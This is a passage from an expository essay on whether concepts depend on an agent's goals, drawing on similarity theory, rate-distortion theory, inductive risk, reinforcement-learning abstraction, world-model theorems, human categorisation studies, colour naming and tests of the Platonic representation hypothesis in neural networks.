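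Watanabe concluded that we can call some things more similar than others only if we give some predicates more weight than others. Blumson also defends unequal weights, based on how natural or important a property is. He rejects the idea that the real problem is having infinitely many properties to count, because the argument works just as well for a finite number, as it does with four mushrooms.

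Do the weights have to come from goals? *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) takes roughly this position, arguing that the concepts people use for knowledge have to merge with evaluations that depend on the occasion. But the theorem shows only that the weights can't be equal. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) starts from the same theorem and gives more weight to predicates that a shorter computer program can generate. This is a preference for simplicity, which is a standard that the eater and the dyer could share. (The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and with only four kinds of mushroom the choice of language could make all the difference.)

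A preference for simplicity would probably favour "red" over "either red and safe or brown and toxic", but not obviously over "toxic", which seems just as simple.

We could also count only the seven features that a botanist would list. The red safe mushroom then shares six features with the red toxic one and only one with the brown safe one, as a botanist would expect. But this gives toxicity one seventh of the weight, and the eater has good reason to give it nearly all. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a learner needs standards. Goals may influence the weights, but the theorem doesn't show that they must.

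### Compression depends on which errors count

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, is the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect summaries. Let X be what is really there and Y be what the agent remembers. A distortion function d(X, Y) assigns a cost to remembering Y when the truth is X. If the agent will accept an average cost of at most D, the least information it needs to store is

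R(D) = the minimum of I(X; Y) over all encodings whose average d(X, Y) is at most D,

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y carries about X. The theory gives the best possible compression once someone has supplied the distortion function, but nothing in the theory determines what that function should be.

The dyer ends up 1 worse off than with the right choice if he uses a brown mushroom or wastes a red one. The eater ends up 1 worse off after wasting a safe mushroom and 10 worse off after eating a toxic one. Each needs 1 bit per mushroom to avoid all mistakes, but the dyer needs to know whether it is red or brown, and the eater whether it is safe or toxic.

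Now suppose their memories can store only half a bit per mushroom, averaged over a long run. Using his best method, the dyer gets the colour wrong for about 11% of mushrooms, equally often in each direction, and earns about 0.39 per mushroom. Using hers, the eater throws away about 29% of the safe mushrooms, almost never keeps a toxic one, and earns about 0.35 per mushroom. If she instead sorted by toxicity with the dyer's pattern of mistakes, 11% of her "safe" basket would be toxic, and she would do better to eat nothing.

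The dyer's interest in colour and the eater's interest in toxicity lead them to select different properties to track. The eater's willingness to throw away good mushrooms affects where she draws the line between "safe" and "toxic". Someone who considered throwing away a good mushroom as bad as eating a toxic one would draw that line somewhere else. In this case, a goal influences the boundary of an ordinary factual concept.

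### Whether an agent can report probabilities instead

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required depended on how serious a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the possibility of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

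The eater's case makes the threshold exact. Suppose that her test gives only the probability p that a mushroom is toxic. If she eats it, she can expect

1 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 1 − 11p,

which is positive only if p is less than 1/11, or about 9%. For her, "safe enough to eat" means a chance of poison below 1 in 11. If poison cost her 100, it would mean a chance below 1 in 101.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that people may use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and the consequences of error differ for each, so no single threshold for acceptance would suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 9% has accepted the claim that the probability is 9%. Jeffrey denied that giving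 a hypothesis a probability means accepting a further hypothesis about that probability.

Jeffrey's proposal works well if the forager has plenty of labels, because she can write "9%" on a mushroom without knowing who will eat it. It works less well if she has only two baskets. Suppose her test results are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a pig farmer also wants mushrooms. His pigs gain 1 from a safe mushroom and lose only 1 from a toxic one, so he should use any mushroom less than 50% likely to be toxic.

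If the forager divides the mushrooms at a 1 in 11 chance of being toxic, the eater earns about 0.045 per mushroom and the farmer about 0.083. If she divides them at 50%, the farmer earns 0.25, but mushrooms in the low-risk basket have a 25% chance of being toxic on average, so the eater leaves them all. No single division is best for both people, and the forager still has to choose one even if she refuses to consider what the mushrooms are for.

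More baskets would reduce the conflict. With a label for each whole percentage, she could serve both of them almost perfectly. But a customer who would lose 1,000 from a toxic mushroom needs the chance of poison to be below 0.1%, and the label "0%" would cover everything up to 0.5%. So the number of decimal places she needs depends on what her customers stand to gain or lose.

A limited agent also has to choose which probabilities to estimate. The forager can let other people set the thresholds, but she still has to choose which of the many possible predicates to test for, and Jeffrey's reply doesn't settle that choice.

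Thresholds matter only if some cases fall near them. If the test nearly always gave a result below 1% or above 99%, the eater and the farmer could use the same two baskets, because any threshold in the gap would suit them both. As with the casino's coins, goals have to determine the threshold only when there is no such gap.

### What changes when an agent has many goals

So far each person has had one goal. Suppose instead that the forager needs food after half of her trips and dye after the other half, and that she has to sort the mushrooms before she knows which she will need. With two baskets she can earn at most 0.25 per mushroom on average, and with three she can earn 0.375. To earn 0.5, as the eater and the dyer each did by specialising, she needs four baskets, one for each combination of colour and toxicity.

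Researchers in reinforcement learning study this kind of sorting as state abstraction, which treats different states of the environment as the same. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared several rules for deciding when an agent may do this. The strictest rule merges two states only if each action brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of states. A looser rule merges states if each action has the same long-run value in both, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The loosest merges any states with the same best action.

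For example, if a safe brown mushroom were worth 2 and a safe red one 1, the loosest rule would merge them because the eater should eat both, but the other two rules would keep them apart. Looser rules save more memory but discard more information. Li, Walsh and Littman found that under the loosest rule, a standard learning method may settle on behaviour that isn't the best.

All these rules take the rewards as given. Even the strictest one merges mushrooms that differ only in colour when it uses the eater's rewards, and mushrooms that differ only in toxicity when it uses the dyer's.

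Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applies similar reasoning to an agent's model of the world. If the agent can represent only so much, the argument goes, it should use its capacity on whatever helps it plan. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. A policy is a rule for acting, and each function gives an estimate of how valuable every state is. A Bellman update improves such an estimate by looking one step ahead:

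new value of a state = expected immediate reward + discounted average value of the next state.

A model can be false and still pass this test. For example, a model might correctly predict that half of tomorrow's mushrooms will be toxic but wrongly predict that all of them will be red, when half will be brown. Its updates are correct for the eater, who cares only about toxicity, but the dyer would expect every mushroom to be red and would overestimate what tomorrow is worth. Grimm argues that this principle helps explain several successful programs, including MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go without being told the rules. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that traditional methods of learning a model ignore what the agent will use it for, and may spend effort on irrelevant aspects of the environment.

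Adding policies or functions to the test can only reduce the set of models that pass. For example, a function might give the value 1 to one state and 0 to all others. Two models that agree about rewards can agree on the update for this function only if they agree on the probability of reaching that state. If the test includes one such function for each state, and policies that try every action, only models with the correct probabilities pass. A model that can serve any goal must therefore be accurate about everything the test covers.

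Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a related result for an agent that must use the same internal labels for all of its tasks. If two states have different payoffs in any task, merging them remains harmful however many tasks are added, so adding tasks never reduces the number of distinctions the agent needs. That number can rise quickly, because each new yes-or-no goal can divide every existing group in two. Twenty suitable goals are enough to separate more than a million kinds of thing.

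Goals matter again if the agent has too few labels for all these distinctions. Dalla Riva shows that the best grouping then depends on how much weight each task has. His example is a bird of prey, which does well to perceive movement in fine detail and the texture of stationary objects only roughly. The result also depends on how we measure mistakes. Dalla Riva uses the squared error in the predicted payoff. By that measure, a forager with two baskets should sort by toxicity unless she needs dye about thirty times as often as food, because mistaking a payoff of −10 for +1 is such a large error. If we instead measure what she earns, the two sortings are equally good when she needs food and dye equally often.

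### Flexible goals and accurate perception

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, used evolutionary simulations to test whether varied goals favour accurate perception. They were responding to Hoffman's claim that evolution favours perceptions that track payoffs rather than the world. In their example, a frog's eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs were its only task, the frog could perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since both would kill the eggs. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it has to tell these pools apart.

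Their simulated agents chose among 11 resources, which we can think of as pools numbered from freshest to saltiest. Each agent saw every pool as either red or green. A task assigned a payoff to each pool, and the agent always knew which task it was doing but couldn't change how the pools looked. The researchers called an agent's perception veridical, or accurate, if its colours followed the order of the pools, for example if it saw the first five as red and the other six as green, but not if it saw both ends as red and the middle as green.

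Each simulation started with 1,000 agents with random colour schemes, so only about 1% of the schemes were veridical. The agents made 100 choices per generation, and those that earned more left more offspring, with occasional mutations. After 1,500 generations with a single task, the most common scheme was veridical in only 8% of simulations. This rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

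Fewer tasks were enough if they were very different from each other. In Berke and colleagues' simulations with just two tasks, veridical schemes came to dominate every time when the payoffs hardly overlapped, and 91% of the time when the payoffs overlapped by about half.

"Veridical" is a modest standard in these simulations, because an agent can meet it and still ignore most of the differences between the pools. An agent that sees the first five pools as red, for example, can't tell the first from the fifth. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the agents split the pools five and six, as evenly as possible. The agents' goals still determined which scheme was best, but they did so together rather than individually. With so many goals, the winning boundary mostly followed the order of the pools.

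The result also depends on similar pools having similar payoffs. If payoffs varied at random from pool to pool, Berke and colleagues would expect schemes that respect the order to have no advantage. They also assume that an animal's goals can't change how things look to it, which many psychologists dispute. If perception could change with the task, the frog could use one set of colours for laying eggs and another for feeding. An animal that perceives more dimensions than it has tasks could devote a separate one to each task. Berke and colleagues suggest that an animal with very few goals, such as a dung beetle, may well perceive only payoffs.

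### What a general agent has to know

Besides perceiving its surroundings, an agent has to know what its actions will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned this, however its designers trained it.

Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see what state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal can be a state to reach, a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is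 at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, its chance must be at least 90% of the best possible.

Under these assumptions, someone who only watches which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out the probability P that an action leads to a given state. The estimate will be wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the agent performs at least half as well as possible on goals with up to 101 subgoals. Its choices then reveal the action's probability of success to within 0.1. The longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the estimate becomes.

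The method offers the agent either-or goals and doesn't require the researcher to look inside it. For example, a gardening robot might water a log that sometimes produces mushrooms. A researcher tells it to either press the left button and then get mushrooms from at most 14 of the next 50 waterings, or press the right button and then get them from more than 14. Its first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If it presses the right button when the number is 14 but the left one when the number is 15, the log probably produces mushrooms about 30% of the time.

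Richens and colleagues also proved that their method doesn't work for an agent whose only goals are ones it must achieve with its next action, because such an agent can choose perfectly without encoding the probabilities. They tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

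One of the theorem's main limitations was that the agent had to see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of it and to agents that choose partly at random, though the estimates are less accurate for random choices. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals, since choices between just two sequences are enough.

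These results count against the idea that a very capable agent could manage with concepts suited to one narrow purpose. An agent that can achieve many different long-term goals has to keep track of what its actions do, and this knowledge is the same whichever goal it is pursuing. For example, a forager who might want food or dye has to know about colour and toxicity on every trip.

But the theorem takes the list of states as given. If the researchers describe mushrooms by colour and toxicity, a competent agent must know how its actions affect both, but if they describe mushrooms only by toxicity, the theorem implies nothing about colour. The list also limits the range of goals, since every goal is about reaching some of those states. So the theorem can't answer Goodman and Watanabe's question of whether one way of dividing the world into states is better than another.

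"World model" can also suggest more than Richens and colleagues proved. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a model. Richens and colleagues mean that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. They don't claim that the agent uses a model to plan, and making choices that contain this information isn't the same as having a particular set of concepts.

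A forager with four baskets has enough information to apply any of the 16 predicates. She could work out which mushrooms are "either red and safe or brown and toxic", but she has no use for the idea and would probably never form it. Even if she had recorded all forty features in a larger case, she couldn't prepare an answer to every possible question in advance. She would have to choose which combinations to recognise immediately and which to work out only when needed. That choice could depend on her goals, on which features go together, or on both.

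## Whether people with different goals form different concepts

Like the forager, people often form a category only when they need it. Psychologists have compared these categories with the ones people already have.

### Categories made for a purpose

In *Ad hoc categories*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1983) compared common categories, such as fruit and birds, with ones that people put together to achieve a goal. One of his examples is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. Common categories mostly follow the way properties cluster in the world, but the fire category groups a dog with a stereo, even though a dog has much more in common with a wolf.

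Barsalou used the fire only as an illustration. In his first experiment, twelve students read short stories, including one about a man in Las Vegas who has double-crossed the Mafia. For that story, they circled which of six options were ways to escape being killed, then ranked all six from best example to worst. Across eight categories, agreement between the students' rankings averaged 0.87 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). But Barsalou had included some borderline options, such as moving to Reno, and agreement about whether five of these belonged was only 0.17. Knowing the goal was enough for the students to rank the options similarly, but not to agree on which borderline ones belonged.

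In a later experiment, students agreed about equally well on which examples were typical of common and ad hoc categories. But the examples they recalled varied more for ad hoc categories. When twenty students each wrote down the first four examples that came to mind, their 80 answers contained about 20 different items for a common category and 37 for an ad hoc one.

Barsalou also gave 24 students sets of four items and asked what the items had in common. This was easy for apple, orange, banana and peach. "Get involved in local politics", "get rich", "have a garage sale" and "go to school" are all ways to make friends, but this is hard to see without reading about a lonely man who has moved to California. For ad hoc categories like this one, agreement between the students' answers was 0.59 without such stories and 0.90 with them.

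This is good evidence that goals influence selection. The students could form the category of ways to make friends, but it became obvious to them only when somebody in a story needed it. Their concepts of a school and a garage sale didn't have to change. The experiments show less about what is special about goals, because several of the ad hoc categories, such as "things that can float" and "things that have a smell", serve no obvious purpose. Barsalou thinks the differences in memory arose because people had used the common categories more often.

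An ad hoc category can also become permanent. Barsalou and a colleague had students work with such categories for a week. Afterward, the students could judge how many members of each category they had seen as well as they could for common categories. Someone who often goes camping probably comes to remember "things to take on a camping trip" in the same way. People with different goals may therefore have different concepts stored in memory, even if any of them could construct the others' concepts when asked.

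Goals can also influence which members of a category count as typical. A typical piece of furniture resembles other furniture. In earlier work, Barsalou found that resemblance did not affect typicality in categories that cut across groups of similar things. The best examples of "things not to eat on a diet" are the ones with the most calories, even if they have little else in common.

### Planning with part of the scene

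Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied selection in a task where they could calculate what a person needed to notice. Participants found their way through mazes on a screen, and after each one they reported how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers compared these reports with a model that decides what to represent by calculating

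value of a representation = usefulness of the plan made with it − cost of the items in it.

A maze with seven obstacles has 2^7 = 128 possible representations, from one that includes no obstacles to one that includes them all. The model selects the one with the highest value, so it leaves out any obstacle that isn't worth the effort of thinking about. People's awareness and memory of the obstacles varied as the model predicted.

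An obstacle may matter for one route and not another, so the goal influenced which obstacles people kept in mind. But they presumably all had the same concept of an obstacle. The experiment shows that people select which objects to think about, but it is weaker evidence about how they sort objects into kinds.

More recent work suggests that the goal is only part of the explanation. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its neighbours, even those that made no difference to the route. People also came closer to the model's ideal when most of the relevant obstacles were on the same side of the screen. Both effects depend on how visual attention works, which is probably much the same whatever route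 someone wants to take.

A more basic problem is that the model has to evaluate all the obstacles to determine which ones it can leave out. This is manageable with 128 representations, but each extra object doubles the number. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose that people build a representation as they imagine what will happen, rather than choosing all of it in advance. They look where the imagined events are heading and add an object when they find one that could affect the result. A model that works like this encodes only a few of the objects but still makes useful predictions.

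### Trees and the people who work with them

In these experiments, the researchers assigned the goals, which lasted a few minutes. Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997), in *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, studied goals that people had pursued for years. They asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers to sort trees into groups and then reason about them.

Taxonomists and maintenance workers both sorted the trees mainly by their physical features, but weighted those features differently. Landscapers, whose job is to choose suitable trees for a site, sorted them by how people use them. The researchers then asked which trees were likely to share an unfamiliar property. The taxonomists' and maintenance workers' answers followed their own groupings, but the landscapers' answers didn't, and were closer to botanical relationships.

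A landscaper therefore seems to have at least two ways of grouping trees, and uses whichever suits the question. If the researchers had stopped after the sorting task, they might have concluded that landscapers have different concepts from taxonomists. *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* (Solomon, Medin and Lynch, 1999) argues more generally that sorting is only one of the things people do with concepts.

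In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) describe a difference that is harder to explain as two uses of the same concept. They asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees on how good an example of a tree each one was. Novices gave high ratings to familiar trees, while experts gave high ratings to tall trees and low ratings to weedy ones. Neither group based its ratings on how similar a tree was to the others. The experts' concept of a tree seems to include an idea of what a tree should be like, which is close to implicit value in the content sense. But a weedy tree is still a tree, and the words "good example" may have encouraged the experts to think about which trees are good.

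Larger differences appear when people reason about disease. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes a study of University of Michigan students and Itzaj Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala. Each group answered questions about local mammals. For example, if wolves and deer have one disease, and wolves and coyotes have another, which disease do all the other mammals on the island have? The students chose the disease of the more varied pair 96% of the time, and the Itzaj chose it 35% of the time.

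The Itzaj understood why a varied sample can be useful. When they imagined buying several bags of corn, they preferred to check one cob from each of two bags rather than two from the same bag. But they also knew a lot about how the animals lived. One participant chose a disease of rats and mice over a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She thought tapirs and squirrels would probably both catch a disease only if something like a bat bit them, while rats and mice live close enough together to infect each other.

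To find out whether culture explained the difference, Coley and colleagues gave similar problems to American tree experts. Taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71%, and maintenance workers 27%. In one problem, one disease affected two kinds of birch and another affected a pine and a willow. Almost all the maintenance workers expected the birch disease to spread to more kinds of tree, often because birches are easily infected and widely planted.

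Culture can't be the whole explanation, since some Americans answered much as the Itzaj did. But the taxonomists and landscapers also had more formal education than the maintenance workers, so we can't be sure that their jobs made the difference. Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) studied the same three professions more fully in *Expertise and category-based induction*. They found that the experts overall showed little preference for varied pairs and relied more on how diseases spread and which trees are closely related.

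These studies show that people with different kinds of experience use different facts to make predictions, but not that their categories have different boundaries. A taxonomist and a maintenance worker can disagree about where the birch disease will spread while agreeing on which trees are birches.

### What different cultures agree on

Atran, Medin and Ross report in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* that anthropologists have found similar classifications of plants and animals in all societies. If goals were the main influence on concepts, we would expect people who live very differently to classify nature very differently. The similarity is especially clear for everyday kinds such as oak and trout, which tend to correspond to a biologist's genera or species. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that people in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for what he counted as 137 species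 of bird.

Coley and colleagues also tested whether the Itzaj and American students rely on the same kinds when they generalise. They asked the students, for example, how likely it is that all fish have an enzyme if all trout have it, and asked the Itzaj similar questions about diseases. Both groups were much more willing to generalise to all trout or all oaks than to all fish or all trees. They were about as willing to generalise to all oaks as to a narrower group, such as all red oaks.

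The students' answers surprised the researchers because in earlier experiments American students had known most about broad categories such as "tree" and "fish". Many of the students knew very little about oaks, so they can't have learned from experience that oaks have a lot in common. Coley and colleagues suggest that the students relied on language. English speakers can tell from the name "red oak" that red oaks are a kind of oak, and people tend to assume that things with the same simple name are alike. Atran, Estin and colleagues suggest instead that people everywhere expect each basic kind of living thing to have a hidden essence, perhaps because they evolved to do so.

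On either explanation, some of the agreement comes from what people share rather than from the world. But neither explains why everyday kinds match biologists' kinds so closely. Expecting each kind to have an essence isn't enough to determine which trees count as oaks. The simplest explanation is that oaks resemble each other and differ from other trees in many ways at once, and that people notice this whatever they want from trees.

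People agree less about broader groups. Many Itzaj grouped monkeys, kinkajous and other climbing mammals together because they live in trees, and the otter by itself because it lives in water. Michigan students sorted mammals mostly by size. The world seems to determine which animals are otters more firmly than it determines which larger group otters belong in, so people's ways of life can have more influence on the larger groups.

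Plants and animals may also be unusually favourable examples for the view that the world determines which concepts people form. Hampton thinks that relatively few everyday words have a meaning that depends on a natural kind experts can identify. He classes most ordinary words as social concepts, which develop through conversation and custom.

### Where colour words divide

Shades of colour run into each other, without gaps like those between oaks and other trees, so nothing in the light itself determines where orange ends. This makes colour words a good place to check whether people's needs influence the boundaries of concepts. Researchers distinguish how similar shades look to people (perceptual structure) from how often speakers have to refer to each shade (communicative need).

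Suppose a language has only two words for red, orange and yellow, and speakers mean red 45% of the time, orange 45% and yellow 10%. If one word covers both red and orange, a listener has to guess between them and will be wrong 45% of the time overall. If orange and yellow share a word instead, she can always guess orange when she hears it and be wrong only 10% of the time. A single word for red and yellow would lead to just as few mistakes, but they would be bigger because red and yellow look less alike. The best vocabulary therefore depends on both how often people need to refer to each color and how similar the colors look.

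How much people need to talk about a colour is difficult to measure, but Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Color Naming across Languages Reflects Color Use*, estimated it from thousands of photographs in which people had marked the important objects. The objects tended to have warmer colours than the backgrounds, which suggests that people have more reason to talk about warm colours. Gibson and colleagues also found that languages, including that of the Tsimane' people in the Bolivian Amazon, generally convey warm colours more precisely than cool ones.

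Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Compression in Human Color Naming and Its Evolution*, used a close relative of rate-distortion theory. They found that many vocabularies come close to the best possible compromise between being simple and conveying colours accurately. But they estimated speakers' needs from the way languages name colours. This risks circularity, because a vocabulary is more likely to look well suited to its speakers' needs if we inferred those needs from vocabularies. In a later paper, Zaslavsky and colleagues argued that perceptual structure alone could explain the difference between warm and cool colours, although they still found signs that need influences colour naming in other ways.

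Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Colors*, estimated how much speakers of each of 130 languages need to refer to different shades. They based the estimates on the shades that speakers choose as the best example of each colour word, then used the estimates to predict which other shades the word covers. Demand for some shades was about 30 times as high as for others. It was high for the colours of ripe fruits that primates eat, which supports the estimates with evidence independent of the vocabularies. Demand also varied between languages, partly according to where the speakers lived.

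This is the best evidence from people that needs can influence where a concept's boundary falls, not just which concepts people select. But "need" in these studies means only how often a shade comes up. People might often mention red because they want to eat red fruit, or because many things around them are red. The studies also measure words, and a Japanese speaker who calls two shirts *ao* can still see that one is blue and the other green.

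### Good and bad in the meaning of words

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues looked for evaluations in the meanings of ordinary words. In one study, they asked 100 students to rate 20 words, including "boulder", "sin" and "tornado", on 50 scales such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that explain many related ratings. The largest dimension ran from good to bad and accounted for about a third of the variation. The next two, which Osgood called potency and activity, each accounted for less than a tenth. Osgood's team later found the same three dimensions in many other languages, and researchers have since looked for the good–bad dimension in language models.

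These ratings show that people readily attach an evaluation to almost any word, but not that the evaluation determines what the word applies to. A storm-chaser and a farmer could give "tornado" opposite ratings for goodness and still agree about which storms are tornadoes. How much of the variation evaluation accounts for also depends on which scales the researchers provide. Someone who has to rate a boulder as kind or cruel can base her answer on little except whether she likes boulders. If more of the scales had been about shape and weight, evaluation would probably have accounted for less of the variation.

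People can also evaluate a concept itself, rather than the things it applies to. In *Concept Appraisal*, Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate concepts on eight scales, including how much you can learn about something from knowing its category and how well they could explain the concept to someone else. The ratings were reliable and helped predict which generalisations participants would make from one category to another. This is evidence that people apply standards to their concepts.

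Thorne and colleagues mention "pest" and "weed" as concepts that people understand differently. Like "poison", these words contain an evaluation, so people's disagreement about them may well come from their different goals. A gardener who digs up dandelions has a reason to call them weeds, but a cook who picks them for a salad doesn't.

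## Whether machines trained for different goals form the same concepts

A taxonomist and a park worker have the same kind of brain and many of the same needs, so we can't infer from their agreement about oaks what a very different mind would do. Two machines can differ far more. Engineers can train one neural network to predict the next word of a text and another to win a video game, then examine what each has learned.

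### Comparing two networks

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs that get similar lists in one also get similar lists in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and the hundredth number in one doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other.

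Suppose researchers show two networks the same 1,024 photographs. For each photograph, they find the ten others with the closest representations in each network. The photograph's score is the fraction of the ten that appear in both sets, so three in common gives a score of 0.3. The networks' overall score is the average across all the photographs. Two identical networks would score 1, and two unrelated ones would score about 0.01, because each would in effect be picking 10 of the other 1,023 photographs at random. To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers give the vision network the photographs and the language network their captions.

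The score measures whether two networks represent the same things as similar, which is close to what a concept does, but it is less informative about where a concept's boundaries lie. Two networks could place every mushroom among the same nearest neighbours even if their users needed different cutoffs for "safe".

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could infer what that world is like from either.

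Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks that differed in design, objective and training data. Those that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more from each other. They then compared vision networks with language networks, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its neighbours (the items it represented as most similar) matched those of the vision networks. But at most 16% of the neighbours were the same, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

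They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Imagine a network that learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time or came from random moments. It does best if the similarity between its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

where P(a) is how often a occurs in general and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If sledges appear in 1% of all scenes but in 5% of scenes near snow, the ratio is 5. Now suppose that every sight has exactly one description. The word for a sledge will then also be five times as common near the word for snow, so a network that only reads would learn the same similarity as one that only sees.

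Real descriptions don't match sights one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that an idea like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is very hard to convey in a photograph. The argument works better for colours. They calculated the similarities between colours from which ones occur together in photographs, and separately from language. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

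### What survived the tests of 2026

A raw similarity score can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more opportunities to match well by chance. Because more capable networks tend to be larger, both effects could be mistaken for convergence.

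Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. A real score counts only if it exceeds a threshold t that shuffled data would rarely pass:

corrected score = (observed score − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if the observed score is below t.

For example, if t is 0.4, an observed score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17.

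Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. CKA, a popular measure, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. The correction lowered its correlation with the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about the relations between things.

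But a neighbour among 1,024 pictures may not be very similar. If the collection contains only a few cars, both networks will match one car with another because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million. The score between vision and language networks for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour in 125. This is still far above chance, but scores for pairs of networks that both handled images, or both handled text, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the match between vision and language held steady. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Gröger and colleagues had found agreement about broad categories.

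When there are more cars to choose from, a vision network might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language network matches its caption with that of another car of the same model. Both networks group cars together, and neither is mistaken, but they use different features to compare one car with another. In a separate test, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, which could mention details such as pose, but agreement between the networks stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. The researchers compare the two kinds of network to animals with different senses, such as a tick, which senses heat gradients, and a bat, which senses echoes.

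Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer became more similar to vision networks as they improved at reasoning tests. Poor captions may be part of the reason. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models using four sets of pictures. With detailed captions written by people, a model's score on a test of general knowledge correlated at 0.66 with its similarity to a vision network. The correlation fell only to 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. With short computer-generated captions, it was 0.26, which could easily be chance. Skill at mathematical problems was not clearly related to similarity, even with the detailed captions.

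With good captions, the best scores between vision and language networks were just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so they didn't answer the objection about fine detail. Together, the tests support a weaker claim than the original, that networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from text come to share many broad categories but organise the members of a category differently.

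### Systems trained on a single reward

These networks had broad training objectives, such as predicting any text on the internet. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions. Most evidence about systems with narrow goals comes from separate studies in reinforcement learning.

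In 2015, DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, and matched or beat human players on 29 of 49 games. Kaj Sotala describes a map of how it represented screens from *Space Invaders*. Screens were close together if the program expected similar future scores from them, in some cases even when they looked different. Some similar-looking screens were far apart because their expected scores differed. This is what we would expect if concepts are tools for gaining reward, but the map doesn't show whether the program had anything like the concept of a ship or a bullet. One reader of Sotala's essay suggested moving the player's ship to the top of the screen. A person could adapt quickly because she would recognise the rearranged objects.

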